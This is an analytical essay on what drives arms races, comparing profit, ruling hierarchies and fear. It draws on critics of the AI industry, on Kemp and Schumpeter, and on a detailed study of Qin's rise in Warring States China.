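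Brennan and colleagues work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the power of large technology companies. They come close to calling profit the main cause. They see the arms race with China as largely an argument that companies find useful. By their account, people with a stake in the industry have used it since the mid-2010s against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently it has been used to justify subsidies and direct investment as well as lighter rules. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* similarly argues that treating the "race" as a national priority props up the industry's business model through government contracts, especially for military and surveillance work.

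Brennan and colleagues also argue that building ever larger models was not inevitable. From about 2012, researchers found they could improve performance just by using more data and computing power, and the companies that already had the most of both moved quickly to extend their lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek later released R1, which was about as capable as the leading American models but needed far less computing power. Within weeks OpenAI announced Stargate, a data centre project with an initial $100 billion.

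Their useful record of the lobbying shows that companies benefit from talk of a race, but it doesn't show that there is no race. British shipbuilders profited from the naval scare of 1909 even though the German fleet was real. The DeepSeek episode is also ambiguous. A company that wanted to protect an advantage in capital would respond to a cheap rival by spending more, but so would a company or country that was afraid of losing its lead.

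Butterick is a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he is hardly neutral. In most of his essay, he argues that AI speeds up existing trends in capitalism, such as the concentration of wealth. But he also gives what he calls the strongest version of the idea, that AI exists because it speeds up these trends. Investors have put unprecedented sums into AI because they expect it to bring in more profit than any earlier technology. That would make profit necessary for AI on its present scale, though not for arms races in general.

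Butterick writes less about the race between developers than about one among their customers. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets the same work done for less. But its competitors can buy the same AI, and so can new firms that never had the staff, and soon the work is worth very little. Butterick calls this a poisoned chalice. The company is in the same position as the cloth makers, except that it has also got rid of the people who made it different from its rivals. Investors may speed up the process. Butterick mentions a company whose shares rose by nearly 25 per cent after it laid off 40 per cent of its employees and credited AI.

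The journalist Garrison Lovely has made both a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker one, from his 2024 post *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, is that developers will become harder to rein in as their systems become more valuable. He argued that an AI model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to "unplug" the New York Stock Exchange than such a model. On this view, profit makes a dangerous project harder to stop, whatever started it.

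Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) gives money a more central role. Its subtitle refers to the industry's "trillion-dollar race to replace us". According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy and points out how openly the companies have stated that aim. If the companies are racing for the wages that employers now pay people, profit looks like the main cause. But Lovely also blames "a tiny group of people" for trying to make everyone else obsolete, and they may have reasons besides money.

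Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by a journalist who has covered it since 2019, leans further that way. Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. According to Hao, they take data and other resources that don't belong to them, depend on badly paid workers in poorer countries, and say that it is all for humanity's benefit. Like the old empires, each company says it has to be strong because a worse rival might win otherwise. Profit matters in Hao's account, but so do the founders' ambitions and a nearly religious belief in artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work. Hao's evidence fits the view that capitalism makes the race worse better than the view that it is the sole or main cause.

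None of these four argues that an arms race requires profit, so the ancient cases don't refute them. But those cases don't support them either, which means they need evidence from elsewhere.

### Could any case count against the view?

This view is suspect because it can be made to fit every example. It attributes races between lords to political accumulation and races between companies to profit. Even the Soviet Union need not be an exception. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff argued that military competition with the West forced Soviet rulers to behave like capitalists, squeezing consumption in order to invest in heavy industry. But if an arms race is enough to make a country capitalist, the claim that capitalism causes arms races becomes largely circular.

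Brenner and Wood define capitalism more narrowly. The historian Neil Davidson complained that their approach is incompatible with the theory that the Soviet Union was state capitalist. He also objected that it separates economics from politics so sharply that no state is really capitalist, only a state that exists under capitalism. But a narrow definition at least makes it possible to find cases that don't fit.

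Brenner's account of the lords is more open to criticism. Anievas and Nisancioglu (2014) argued that he stretched the relation between lord and peasant to include every military and political factor. Duchesne (2016), in *Robert Brenner on Political Accumulation and the Transition to Capitalism*, made a related objection. Brenner had said that the balance of power between lords and peasants shaped Europe's long-term development, but political accumulation is largely about lords fighting other lords. If so, military rivalry accounts for some of the development that Brenner attributed to class.

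Feudal lords fought each other partly because they lived off force, but they could fight only because nobody above them was strong enough to stop them. Brenner himself assumes that feudalism had many competing jurisdictions. His theory therefore seems to need the condition that Herz and Waltz thought important, the absence of a higher authority, and to add a reason for the fighting.

The best defence of the view is that it predicts the pace and direction of technical change as well as the existence of races. Where rulers live by force, improvement should go mostly into armies, fortresses and tax collection, speeding up in wartime and slowing once the danger has passed. Producers who depend on markets should keep making improvements in peacetime, including to goods with no military use, because these save labour. An ancient kingdom in which private producers kept investing in labour-saving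 equipment for generations would count against the theory, as would a capitalist country where technology advanced only when war threatened.

Brenner accepted a test of this kind. Other historians had found that medieval farming became more productive in some places. He replied that almost all of these gains were in output per acre, and that peasants achieved them by working harder rather than by using more or better equipment. Evidence about medieval tools and working hours could show that this reply is wrong.

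For AI, the view predicts that developers will favour whatever replaces the most paid labour, and will keep going even if no foreign rival is close behind. The first prediction is loose, because a drive for profit is compatible with both enormous models and tiny ones. Brennan and colleagues note that Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google also released small, cheap models when they saw a market for them. The second prediction is better, because it distinguishes this view from its main competitor, which holds that fear of China drives American developers. If that were so, they should slow down when China falls behind, whereas if they are driven by the need for a return, they should slow down when investors lose interest.

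An earlier American programme offers only slight evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars of public money on the Strategic Computing Initiative, because it hoped for new military capabilities and worried that Japan would come to dominate AI. Brennan and colleagues cite the programme as a warning against large bets on computing power, but it also shows that a government can start an AI race out of rivalry, before there is a large commercial market to fight over. The programme failed to meet its own goals and lost its funding. Brenner or Wood might say that technical change stalls when no one's livelihood depends on continuing it, but a simpler explanation is that the technology didn't work yet.

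## The view that rulers and hierarchies produce races

A third view is that arms races are caused by the people who rise to the top and the kind of society that lets them rise. If either fear or the market explains arms races, it hardly matters who is in charge, because anyone who inherited a threatened kingdom, or a firm with cheaper rivals, would have to act much as their predecessor did.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, holds a version of this view. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp 2025) calls a society like ancient Rome a Goliath rather than a civilisation, and defines a Goliath as a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Those at the top of these hierarchies enforce the ranking with penalties, including violence. Rome's hierarchies placed emperor over subject, master over slave, rich over poor and men over women.

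In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp said he thought only Goliaths fall into multipolar traps. He prefers to call them "Goliath traps". He dislikes the name "Moloch" because it makes the problem seem too ethereal to overcome, and "multipolar trap" because these are "things that don't happen to everyone". The first states appeared about 5,100 years ago and our species is about 300,000 years old, so on his account people lived without arms races for nearly all of their history.

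### How hierarchies form and spread

Kemp thinks a Goliath needs three things. The first is a resource that others can see, steal and store, and grain is the standard example. People in New Guinea began farming at about the same time as Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which don't keep well, and they never formed a state. The second is a weapon that a small group can keep to itself, such as a bronze sword. The third is land that is hard to leave, because a ruler has to bargain with people who can walk away.

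These conditions make domination possible, but somebody also has to want it. Kemp argues that everyone wants status, and that people get it either by earning prestige, as a good hunter does by being useful, or by threatening others, as a bully does. Foragers who live as equals stop bullies with measures that range from ridicule to execution. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa shot a man called /Twa, who had killed three people, with so many poisoned arrows that he "looked like a porcupine". Such measures are harder to use against a ruler who controls the food supply and employs guards.

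The people most inclined to dominate others tend to score high on psychopathy, narcissism and a readiness to manipulate, which psychologists call the dark triad. Kemp adds that power makes many people who hold it less empathetic, and that frightened people are more willing to obey a strong leader. A king can therefore gain from having dangerous neighbours, even if he would rather not fight them.

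Goliaths then spread by war. Grain fed more people, and so more soldiers. Crowded towns bred diseases that did more harm to outsiders than to the townspeople who had survived them. Better weapons needed miners, and few people would have worked in an ancient mine by choice. Kemp told The Great Simplification that these societies took over because they were better at warfare, not because they were better for the people in them.

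Kemp draws the same lesson about modern dangers. *'Self-termination is most likely'* (Carrington, 2025), a Guardian interview, quotes him as blaming nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on a few rich, secretive and powerful groups. "It is not about human nature," he said. He counts companies among these groups and says they compete for profit as well as power, so he holds capitalism partly responsible, but he thinks the problem is several thousand years older than capitalism.

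### Why a king might want a race that his subjects don't

The games in the first section treated each kingdom as one player, but a king can gain from a war that is a bad investment for his kingdom. Suppose a campaign costs the kingdom 100 in taxes and lost harvests and has an even chance of capturing land worth 120. If it fails, the border stays where it was. The expected return is 60, so the kingdom loses 40 on average. But if the king bears only 20 of the cost and keeps all the land, he gains 40 on average.

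Two such kings may be in deadlock, since each prefers the contest to a lasting peace. Their subjects would be better off if both sides stayed at home, so for them the same war is a coordination failure. Whether a deal exists that everyone prefers therefore depends on whether we count the kings or only their subjects.

Kemp's proposed remedy is to change who decides, by putting juries of randomly chosen citizens above governments and large companies. He is sure such a jury would have refused to approve the first atomic test in July 1945, after Germany's defeat, if scientists had told the jurors they couldn't rule out setting fire to the atmosphere.

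That is less obvious than he suggests. The United States was still at war with Japan, and when Gallup asked Americans that August about the atomic bombing of Japanese cities, 85 per cent approved. By then they knew that the bomb had not ignited the atmosphere, so the poll doesn't show what a jury would have decided in July. But it suggests that ordinary people can want a terrible weapon when they think it will end a war.

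Kemp also points to laboratory games, in which people often cooperate once they can talk to each other. He says that those who don't are disproportionately people trained in economics or high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He cites Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who documented many communities that managed shared land and water without ruining them. But those communities generally watched their members and punished cheats, and rival kingdoms have nobody to do this for them.

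He then asks his listeners to imagine the United States, Russia or ExxonMobil as a person. The person would boast, give almost nothing to the needy, stockpile weapons and suspect the neighbours. But the security dilemma leads us to expect stockpiling and suspicion even from a state run by decent people, so these habits don't show whether the rulers are the cause.

Kemp's point about collusion is more useful. Fossil fuel companies compete for customers but lobby together against climate policy. With official approval, the Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, a tool for breaking into mobile phones, to Gulf states that Kemp counts among Israel's enemies. He thinks this looks more like a racket than an arms race. If powerful rivals can cooperate when it benefits them, we should be suspicious when they say that cooperation is impossible.

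### Schumpeter's warriors with nothing left to fight for

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter reached a similar view a century earlier. In his essay *The Sociology of Imperialism* (1918–19), he defined imperialism as "the object-less disposition of a state to expansion by force without assigned limits". He thought that perhaps most wars in history had been fought without sufficient reason.

Schumpeter thought that peoples become warlike through circumstance, not simply by birth. A people that must fight to survive develops a warrior class and habits to match. When the danger passes, the class remains and seeks more wars, because war is what it is good at and what justifies its position. He called the result an atavism, something left over from conditions that no longer exist.

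Ancient Egypt was one of Schumpeter's examples. It had built up its army in wars it needed to fight, but afterwards, he wrote, "the machine now created the wars it required" (quoted in Schlesinger 1970). He didn't think this was true of every empire in every period. In a passage on Rome that Mises Wire reproduces, he found an unbounded will to conquer between the Punic Wars against Carthage and the reign of Augustus. He thought most later emperors fought to hold what they had.

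In Brenner's account, medieval lords fought because it was the best way to raise their incomes, whereas Schumpeter's warriors go on fighting even when the gains are doubtful. But a successful war usually brings in land and captives, so it's hard to tell afterwards whether the king wanted those things or just wanted to win. Wars that predictably lost money would be better evidence for Schumpeter.

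Schumpeter's essay was also an answer to the Marxists of his day. Jacobin's *Joseph Schumpeter and the Economics of Imperialism* (2022) explains that he blamed the wars of his time on precapitalist forces that had survived in European society, not on the logic of capitalism. In an extract reprinted as *Capitalism Will (Eventually) Displace Imperialism* (2015), he also argued that capitalism wears away the impulse to make war. In his view, people who must compete for a living have little energy left for conquest, and they get used to counting costs and come to see war as a distraction from work.

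He knew that some businessmen profit from war, and that firms with a monopoly at home might want protected markets abroad. But he thought they could bring about wars only by allying with the nobles and officers whom Europe had inherited from its absolute monarchies. As evidence, he pointed to the peace movements that arose wherever capitalism developed, starting in England, and to governments that now had to present every war as defensive. He expected the United States, which had the fewest remnants of aristocracy, to be the least imperialist country.

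If this is right, it counts against the theory that profit causes arms races, since more capitalism should mean fewer of them. But Schumpeter's American evidence is poor. He wrote that Mexico "remained unconquered", although the United States had taken about half of its territory in 1848. The American historian Schlesinger added that Schumpeter had overlooked the possibility that modern wars would create a new warrior class, and thought something like it had happened in the United States. By Schumpeter's own reasoning, a capitalist country's wars could leave behind an army that needed more of them, as Egypt's early wars did.

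Schumpeter's theory is also limited because it offers a reason for capitalist countries to fight less, but none for their companies to slow down. He thought that the energy people no longer spent on conquest would go mostly into industry, and he named the captain of industry as the type of person this produced.

### What to look for in the ancient kingdoms

When his enemies get weaker, a king who arms out of fear can spend less, but one who arms out of ambition should arm faster, because conquest has become easier. If rulers cause arms races, the races should therefore depend more on what rulers stand to gain than on the threats they face. Some of the spending should also do more for a king's rank than for his safety, as some historians suspect the giant Hellenistic warships did.

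If rulers and hierarchies produce arms races, subjects should have to be forced to bear the burden. Plenty of evidence shows that they were, and Kemp notes that the builders of the Great Wall of China meant it to keep people in as well as raiders out. But a kingdom that armed purely in self-defence would need conscription too, since each farmer would rather someone else did the fighting. How people voted when they could is better evidence. In Athens, the citizens who voted for naval expeditions included many of the men who would row in them, and they still acquired an empire.

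Kemp could answer that Athens kept slaves and excluded women from politics, so it was a Goliath too. That is fair by his definition, but it makes nearly every society with written records a Goliath.

The remaining prediction, that people without strong hierarchies should race less, can only be tested with archaeology. Kemp relies on a survey by Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites, all older than 10,000 BC. Only six sites had any possible sign of violence, and the evidence was beyond dispute only at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where 24 of 58 skeletons showed such signs. This is hard to reconcile with Gat's claim that hunter-gatherers lived with a security dilemma and ran arms races.

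This evidence doesn't refute Gat, though. By Kemp's figures, about half a million people lived in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia combined towards the end of this period, so a band that disliked its neighbours could move. Gat would also expect less fighting where there was less to fight over, so the skeletons can't show whether equality or empty land kept the peace. The cities of the Indus Valley, in what is now Pakistan and India, might be a better test because they were crowded and have left no clear trace of kings, but nobody can read their script. Some later peoples without states also built fortifications, which is a problem for the claim that *only* Goliaths get caught in arms races.

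### Does the trap come back one level up?

Kemp's explanation of how Goliaths spread is a serious problem for his view, because it implies that military competition can impose rulers on people who don't want them. For example, a chief in one valley might take a fifth of the grain harvest to feed fifty armed men, while people in another grain-growing valley share what they have and keep no soldiers. Once the armed men start raiding, the people in the second valley can submit to the chief, find a chief of their own or leave. If the land is hard to leave, they have only the first two choices, and both give them a chief nobody there wanted.

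This is a multipolar trap in which societies give up equality, and at least one society that fell into it was not a Goliath beforehand. The claim that "only Goliaths fall into these traps" may then be true only in the sense that any society that falls into one becomes a Goliath.

Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, asked Kemp whether egalitarian societies had disappeared because others wiped them out or outcompeted them. Kemp agreed that there was a selection effect and called it very powerful. Later in the interview he said that warfare came before the first dominance hierarchies: small raids grew into organised war, which led to a Goliath. If so, hierarchy can't have started the fighting. *The People's History of Collapse*, a detailed summary of his book, instead describes Goliath as the origin of war. It also reports that the best predictors of hierarchy in Seshat, a large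 historical database, are productive farming and the adoption of new military technology.

Other writers lean towards competition as the cause. The anthropologist Arthur Joyce, in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, traces human arms races to environmental changes around the end of the last ice age, which in some regions gave an advantage to people living in larger and more competitive groups. Schumpeter's account also begins with peoples who had to become fighters to survive.

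The farmers of New Guinea give Kemp a partial answer. They had rivals and no common authority for thousands of years but never produced a state, so competition needs something like grain to produce one. They also fought one another often, which is another difficulty for the word "only". Even where grain was available, selection was slow and incomplete. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, many early settlements became unequal and then broke up because people rebelled or left, and the more equal ones tended to last longer.

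A better answer separates how such rulers came to power from what they do once they have it. If competition did put them there, then after a few thousand years of wars that rewarded expansion, many surviving states would have rulers who like expanding. Those rulers wouldn't necessarily stop if somebody guaranteed their borders. The original trap could therefore be real even if the present race is a deadlock.

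I find this a persuasive defence of the claim that rulers matter, but not of Kemp's stronger claim that rivalry traps only Goliaths. His remedy also has a weakness, because a country that handed its decisions to citizens' juries would still have neighbours that hadn't. Kemp cites evidence that more democratic societies cope better with natural disasters and changes of climate, but this doesn't show that they would be better at repelling an invasion. Unless the reformed country could defend itself, its neighbours would have to reform at about the same time, and each would want to know that the others were really doing it.

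## Were the Warring States forced to escalate?

Most of the Warring States were forced to escalate, at least at first. After Wei reorganised itself for war in the fifth century BC, a neighbour that kept its old ways was likely to lose land. Most of the neighbours followed Wei's example, Qin most thoroughly. But fear explains Qin's conduct less well over time, because Qin attacked far more often once it had less to fear.

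States were in real danger of disappearing. Historical accounts mention about 148 states in the Spring and Autumn period (770–481 BC). Only 22 of them survived into the Warring States period that followed, according to Joy Chen's *State Formation and Bureaucratization* (2024).

### From noble armies to conscripts

Early in the Spring and Autumn period, war was largely the business of nobles, who fought from chariots. Much of the army answered to the ruler's ministers rather than to him. The ministers held fiefs, estates with their own subjects and income, and kept private troops there. Joy Chen gives the example of Zhi Zhuangzi, a minister of Jin, who led his private army against Chu after Chu's commanders captured his son.

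Instead of granting a fief, a ruler could create a county, a district run by an official he appointed and could dismiss. Its taxes and troops belonged to the ruler. Jin had founded 49 counties by 532 BC and Chu at least 18. All seven main Warring States later adopted the system. A king who governed through counties could register farmers, tax them and send them to war without a noble's permission. Peasant infantry gradually replaced chariots as the main force.

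Armies probably grew because the population did, and because counties let states conscript more of it. New weapons also helped armies grow. Iron was cheaper and more plentiful than bronze, so a state could arm more men with it, and a farmer could learn to shoot a crossbow with far less practice than a bow. But smiths switched from bronze to iron slowly, finishing only under the Han dynasty, which began in 202 BC. In the *Appendix for “State Formation and Bureaucratization”*, Joy Chen found little evidence that new technology transformed warfare in this period.

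According to Jervis's theory, arms races are worst when attack has the advantage. In China, no single weapon seems to have given attack that advantage, and builders still made city walls from rammed earth, as they had for centuries. But a government with counties could now keep a large army in the field for longer and tax whatever land the army took.

### What Qin asked of a farmer

Qin's main reforms, of 356 and 350 BC, are associated with the minister Shang Yang, although some of them probably began before him or matured after his death. Officials registered households and granted land to the men on the register. In return the state took almost everything beyond what a family needed to live on, through land tax, head tax, labour and military service. Hui cites one estimate that nearly two-thirds of a household's output went to the state, but adds that nobody has analysed the total burden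 systematically.

Prefectures, counties, townships and villages formed a single chain of command from the court to the household. Sima Qian, the Han dynasty historian who wrote the main account of the period, says that Shang Yang also organized families into groups of five and ten, whose members had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment.

Qin then gave its farmers a reason to fight. It replaced inherited status with a system of ranks, eventually twenty, through which most men could rise whatever their birth or wealth. A soldier earned the lowest eight mainly by cutting off enemy heads, though a rich man could buy them with grain. Higher ranks could lead to a post in the army or the government. Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and the Book of Lord Shang*, thinks the system may be "one of the boldest experiments in social engineering worldwide".

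In most ancient armies, a conscript had little to gain from winning and much to lose by being brave, so it made sense to hang back. Qin changed these incentives so that a soldier could expect land and servants if he brought back an enemy's head, and torture or death if he deserted or surrendered.

Chinese Text Project's *Within the Borders*, a chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, gives officers their own quota of 8,000 heads for the siege of a town and 2,000 for a battle in open country. Officers whose army met the quota moved up a rank. A man who became a district commander also received six prisoners as slaves and an income of 600 piculs of grain (a picul is roughly what one man can carry).

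The *Book of Lord Shang* bears Shang Yang's name, but it took shape over the fourth and third centuries BC (Shang and Pines 2017, *The Book of Lord Shang*). The Warring States Project, a research group that dates early Chinese texts, places one chapter after 260 BC, more than 75 years after his death. The text is therefore good evidence of how people who served Qin thought about war, but weaker evidence of what Shang Yang planned in 356 BC. The book describes a state that reshapes farming, culture and government to make every man a good soldier, an ideology that *A “Total War”?* compares to modern total war.

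### How far to trust the numbers

Ancient writers credit the larger kingdoms with armies of several hundred thousand men, and sometimes a million. Many of these figures come from speeches by envoys who were trying to flatter or frighten a king, so they are poor evidence of the armies' actual size.

The most famous casualty figure comes from Changping, where Qin destroyed Zhao's army in 260 BC. Sima Qian says that Qin's general had about 400,000 men killed after they surrendered. Many modern historians think this is far too high. An army that size would have eaten about 300 or 400 tonnes of grain a day, most of it hauled overland through hills. Sima Qian wrote more than 150 years later, under a dynasty that attributed Qin's fall to its cruelty. Qin also rewarded its officers for the number of enemies killed, which gave them a reason to overcount.

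Mass graves near the site confirm that there was a massacre, but not how large it was. Even a tenth of the reported number would have been a disaster for Zhao. In Hui's account, Qin tried to wipe out rival states' soldiers as well as take their land, so that those states couldn't rebuild.

### Who copied whom

The sociologists who debate the causes of these reforms largely agree on their order. The starting dates below come from the exchange with Dingxin Zhao published in *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process* (2004).

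| State | Reforms begin (BC) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wei | 445 | Wei begins to expand in 419 BC |
| Zhao | 403 | Zhao sets up an independent cavalry in 307 BC |
| Chu | 390 | Nobles kill the reformer Wu Qi in 381 BC |
| Qin | 384 | Shang Yang's programmes follow in 356 and 350 BC |
| Qi | 357 | Qi defeats Wei in 341 BC |
| Han | 355 | Han adopts rules for judging its officials |

Ideas spread as people moved between states. According to Sima Qian, Wu Qi and Shang Yang both served in Wei before taking their skills elsewhere, Wu Qi to Chu and Shang Yang to Qin. Qin also had a direct reason to learn from Wei, which had seized a large stretch of Qin's territory west of the Yellow River between 419 and 385 BC.

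Wei grew stronger, its neighbours felt threatened, and they reformed in response, which fits the definition of an arms race well. *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe*, from The Scholar's Stage, points to similar changes in all three places, with mass infantry replacing small noble forces as the number of states fell. If competition produced much the same result in each, Chinese culture is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes in China.

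Zhao's cavalry is a weaker example of forced escalation. King Wuling copied the mounted archers of the peoples to his north rather than a Chinese rival, and had his men wear trousers so that they could ride. He used the new force to conquer Zhongshan, a medium-sized state, and to push the northern frontier outwards. Hui stresses that Zhao did not use it to hold Qin back.

Copying also failed when the six other states needed it most. Waltz expected competitors to imitate whoever is winning. But by 284 BC, when Qin had become the obvious danger, all six except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats, which left them little of the time and revenue that reform required.

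### Did war make them reform?

If the kingdoms reformed because of war, the fighting should have come first. Kiser and Cai (2003) argued in *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China* that it did. Qin had a partly bureaucratic government about two thousand years before European states did, mainly, they argued, because an unusually long period of severe war had left the nobility too weak to resist. War also produced roads and disciplined men who could staff an administration. By their count, there was war in about three-quarters of the years between 722 and 222 BC.

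Dingxin Zhao thought they had reversed cause and effect. He found twenty wars in the Warring States period with more than 20,000 reported casualties, and fifteen of them fell between 317 and 256 BC, after the main wave of reform from about 450 to 350 BC. He also denied that earlier wars had weakened the nobles. Dukes often rewarded nobles with conquered land, and in Jin the nobles grew so powerful that the duke became a puppet.

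His alternative begins inside Jin, whose great families were so busy fighting each other that the state almost stopped expanding. Jin conquered seventeen states in the seventh century BC but only three between 592 and 453 BC, one of which it gave away. Three of the families then divided Jin between them. Having taken power from their own ruler, they knew how dangerous powerful nobles could be, so they governed through appointed officials. Wei had a further reason to reform quickly, because Han's territory almost cut it in two and it had possible enemies on every side. On this account, reform made large wars possible, and those wars then encouraged more reform.

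Kiser and Cai replied that casualties were only one of their four measures of war, along with how long wars lasted, how often they occurred and what share of the population served. Many small wars can wear down a nobility as surely as a few large ones. Kiser and Cai also pointed out that even if large-scale war began only in 405 BC, as Dingxin Zhao believed, five of the six states in the table reformed after that date. The rulers of Wei may have been born nobles, but once they had their own state, they gained by taking power from other nobles.

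That reply works for the later reformers but not for Wei, which moved first. The race therefore seems to have started partly because new rulers were protecting themselves from their own nobility, and then spread because their neighbours felt threatened. Casualty figures are also unreliable for dating the start of large-scale war, since the sources exaggerate them, perhaps more in some periods than in others.

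Joy Chen asked the narrower question of when a ruler would choose a county over a fief. In Chen's model, a noble who holds a fief keeps all its taxes and commands its troops. A county official gets only part of the taxes as pay, and the ruler can dismiss him.

Suppose a district yields 100 in taxes and an enemy of strength 25 attacks it. A defender who spends *m* on his troops wins with probability *m*/(*m* + 25), and gets nothing if he loses. A noble who keeps the full 100 does best to spend 25, which gives him an even chance of winning. An official who receives 36 does best to spend only 5, which gives him one chance in six. A ruler worried about invasion may therefore prefer the noble.

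The official is more useful than the noble for an attack. The noble can stay at home and keep his 100, so if each man would receive 36 per cent of the plunder, the noble will march against the same enemy only for a prize of at least 347. The official loses his post if he refuses, so if his next best living is worth 1, he will march for almost any prize.

To test this, Joy Chen collected records of 58 counties and 37 fiefs that Jin and Chu created between 772 and 496 BC, and checked whether each lay near a border and who was on the other side. Border districts were 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to be fiefs than inland ones. The difference was about 40 points for districts next to a strong neighbour, and there was none for districts next to a weak one. The pattern held after Chen accounted for distance from the capital, suitability for irrigation and whether rulers were sending their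 relatives to the border.

The second test found that after a ruler created a county, his state launched about 0.29 more attacks per decade between 51 and 150 miles from it, an increase of roughly a quarter. Attacks within 50 miles did not change. The records don't say which districts supplied which armies, so Joy Chen had to assume that troops came from nearby.

This counts against the idea that fear of invasion built the centralised state. Zheng, a small state squeezed between Jin and Chu, changed sides thirteen times in 97 years but created hardly any counties. If direct rule was mainly a tool for attack, Qin's unusually thorough use of it looks like preparation for conquest. But the data stop 140 years before Shang Yang's reforms and come from only two states. Wei is also a counterexample to the attack explanation, since it was the most exposed of Jin's three successors and the first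 to centralise.

In *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, an essay on the blog Broadstreet, the political scientist Yuhua Wang questions the link between war and state-building in China more broadly. He accepts that war seems to have helped form the ancient state, but he writes mostly about imperial China between AD 1000 and 1799. His best example is a set of reforms that began in 1069, when nomads threatened the northern frontier. The emperor's ministers tried to build a national army and centralise taxes. Politicians whose relatives were concentrated in one region tended to prefer local protection to paying for a stronger state, and in 1085 the opponents got the reforms abolished.

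So a serious outside threat doesn't guarantee reform, and it didn't in the Warring States either. Chu and Qin both had dangerous neighbours. When Chu's king died in 381 BC, nobles killed Wu Qi and much of his reform programme lapsed. When Qin's duke died in 338 BC, Shang Yang's enemies had him killed too, but Qin kept his laws. Kingdoms that failed to reform suffered in competition with their rivals, but that pressure could not make their nobles accept reform.

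### What Qin wanted

Waltz calls it "internal balancing" when a state builds up its own strength, which suggests that only threatened states do it. Hui prefers "self-strengthening reforms" because a conscript army can attack as well as defend. In her theory, a state that wants to dominate the rest faces two obstacles. Its targets may combine against it, and each conquest is further from home and harder to hold. The state can overcome these obstacles by dividing its enemies, by deceit and brutality, and above all by reforms that let it raise more men and keep the territory it conquers.

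European kings faced the same obstacles, but for a long time they raised armies by hiring mercenaries, borrowing money and selling public offices. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients" because they gave a king more soldiers for the next campaign but left him with debts and corrupt officials. France and the Habsburgs fought each other to exhaustion. Qin instead taxed and conscripted its own people, conquered nearby land first and used it as a base for the next advance.

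Hui's war counts, given in the first section, are the best available evidence of motive. Qin started 11 wars between 656 and 357 BC, about one every 27 years, and 51 between 356 and 221 BC, about one every two years and eight months. It won 47 of those 51, and was the target in only five wars.

Much of what we know about the earlier period comes from a chronicle built around the small state of Lu. For the later period, historians rely heavily on Sima Qian, who complained that Qin had burned the other states' records and left him mainly its own. Qin's wars may therefore be better recorded after 356 BC than its rivals'. This could inflate Qin's share in the counts, but it is unlikely to account for a tenfold rise.

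A better defense of the fear explanation is that when attack has the advantage, even a state that only wants to be safe may strike first, so the number of wars Qin started doesn't prove that it wanted conquest. The early decades fit this reading reasonably well. Qin had recently lost land to Wei, and as late as 312 BC it was weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allied. The *Book of Lord Shang* also contains both motives, fear and the desire for conquest. In a passage quoted on Cliffipedia's *The Book of Lord Shang*, a state that lets its people grow stronger than the government will be "dismembered", while one that does the opposite will "attain supremacy".

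Qin continued its attacks even as the danger to it receded. It often invaded its neighbours while they were fighting one another, when they were least able to threaten it. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they handed over territory without a fight. If Qin had armed out of fear, these concessions should have slowed it down, but it kept pressing both states until each was the size of a single prefecture, and then annexed them.

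In the 230s BC the strategist Li Si urged the king of Qin to finish the conquest quickly. He worried that the other states might recover and form another alliance, and one alliance had beaten Qin only about a decade earlier. But he presented conquest as a rare chance to build an empire, not as a way to survive.

The strongest evidence comes from after 221 BC, when no rival kingdom was left. The First Emperor attacked nomads in the north and pushed deep into the far south, now Guangdong and Guangxi. Hui wrote in an essay for The American Interest that the cost of these campaigns contributed to the dynasty's rapid collapse. The nomads may have been a threat, but it is hard to see what Qin had to fear from the far south.

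This evidence fits a state seeking domination better than one driven by fear, which makes Qin's side of the contest a deadlock in the game-theory sense. No treaty could have made Qin better off unless the other states could threaten it with something worse than the treaty.

Qin's institutions may have strengthened the ambition. The government promised land, slaves and promotion for enemy heads, and it needed war to keep supplying these rewards. Schumpeter remarked that Egypt's war machine went on to create the wars it required, and the same could be true of Qin. But the evidence doesn't show whether Qin's kings wanted conquest and designed the ranks to get it, or whether the ranks created a following that no king could safely disappoint.

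More detailed evidence could show whether Qin acted from fear or ambition in the earlier decades. Hui's total of 51 wars covers both the years before 284 BC, when Qi was still a match for Qin, and the years after. Fear would be the better explanation if Qin mostly attacked whichever neighbour was growing fastest, and ambition if it mostly attacked whichever was weakest or busiest elsewhere. Records of the Qin court's private discussions would also help, particularly if they showed how it responded to a credible offer of peace. The surviving speeches reached us through later writers who already knew the outcome.

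### Six targets that couldn't combine

The clearest coordination failure was among Qin's victims. From the 330s and 320s BC, diplomats urged the weaker states to form a "vertical" alliance against Qin. Qin answered with a "horizontal" strategy, offering each state a separate deal. By Hui's count, Qin's 51 wars drew only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did it no lasting damage.

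Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, also lists eight coalitions against Qin but counts four of them as successes.

| Date (BC) | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failed |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Failed |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Failed |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Succeeded |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Succeeded |
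| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Failed |

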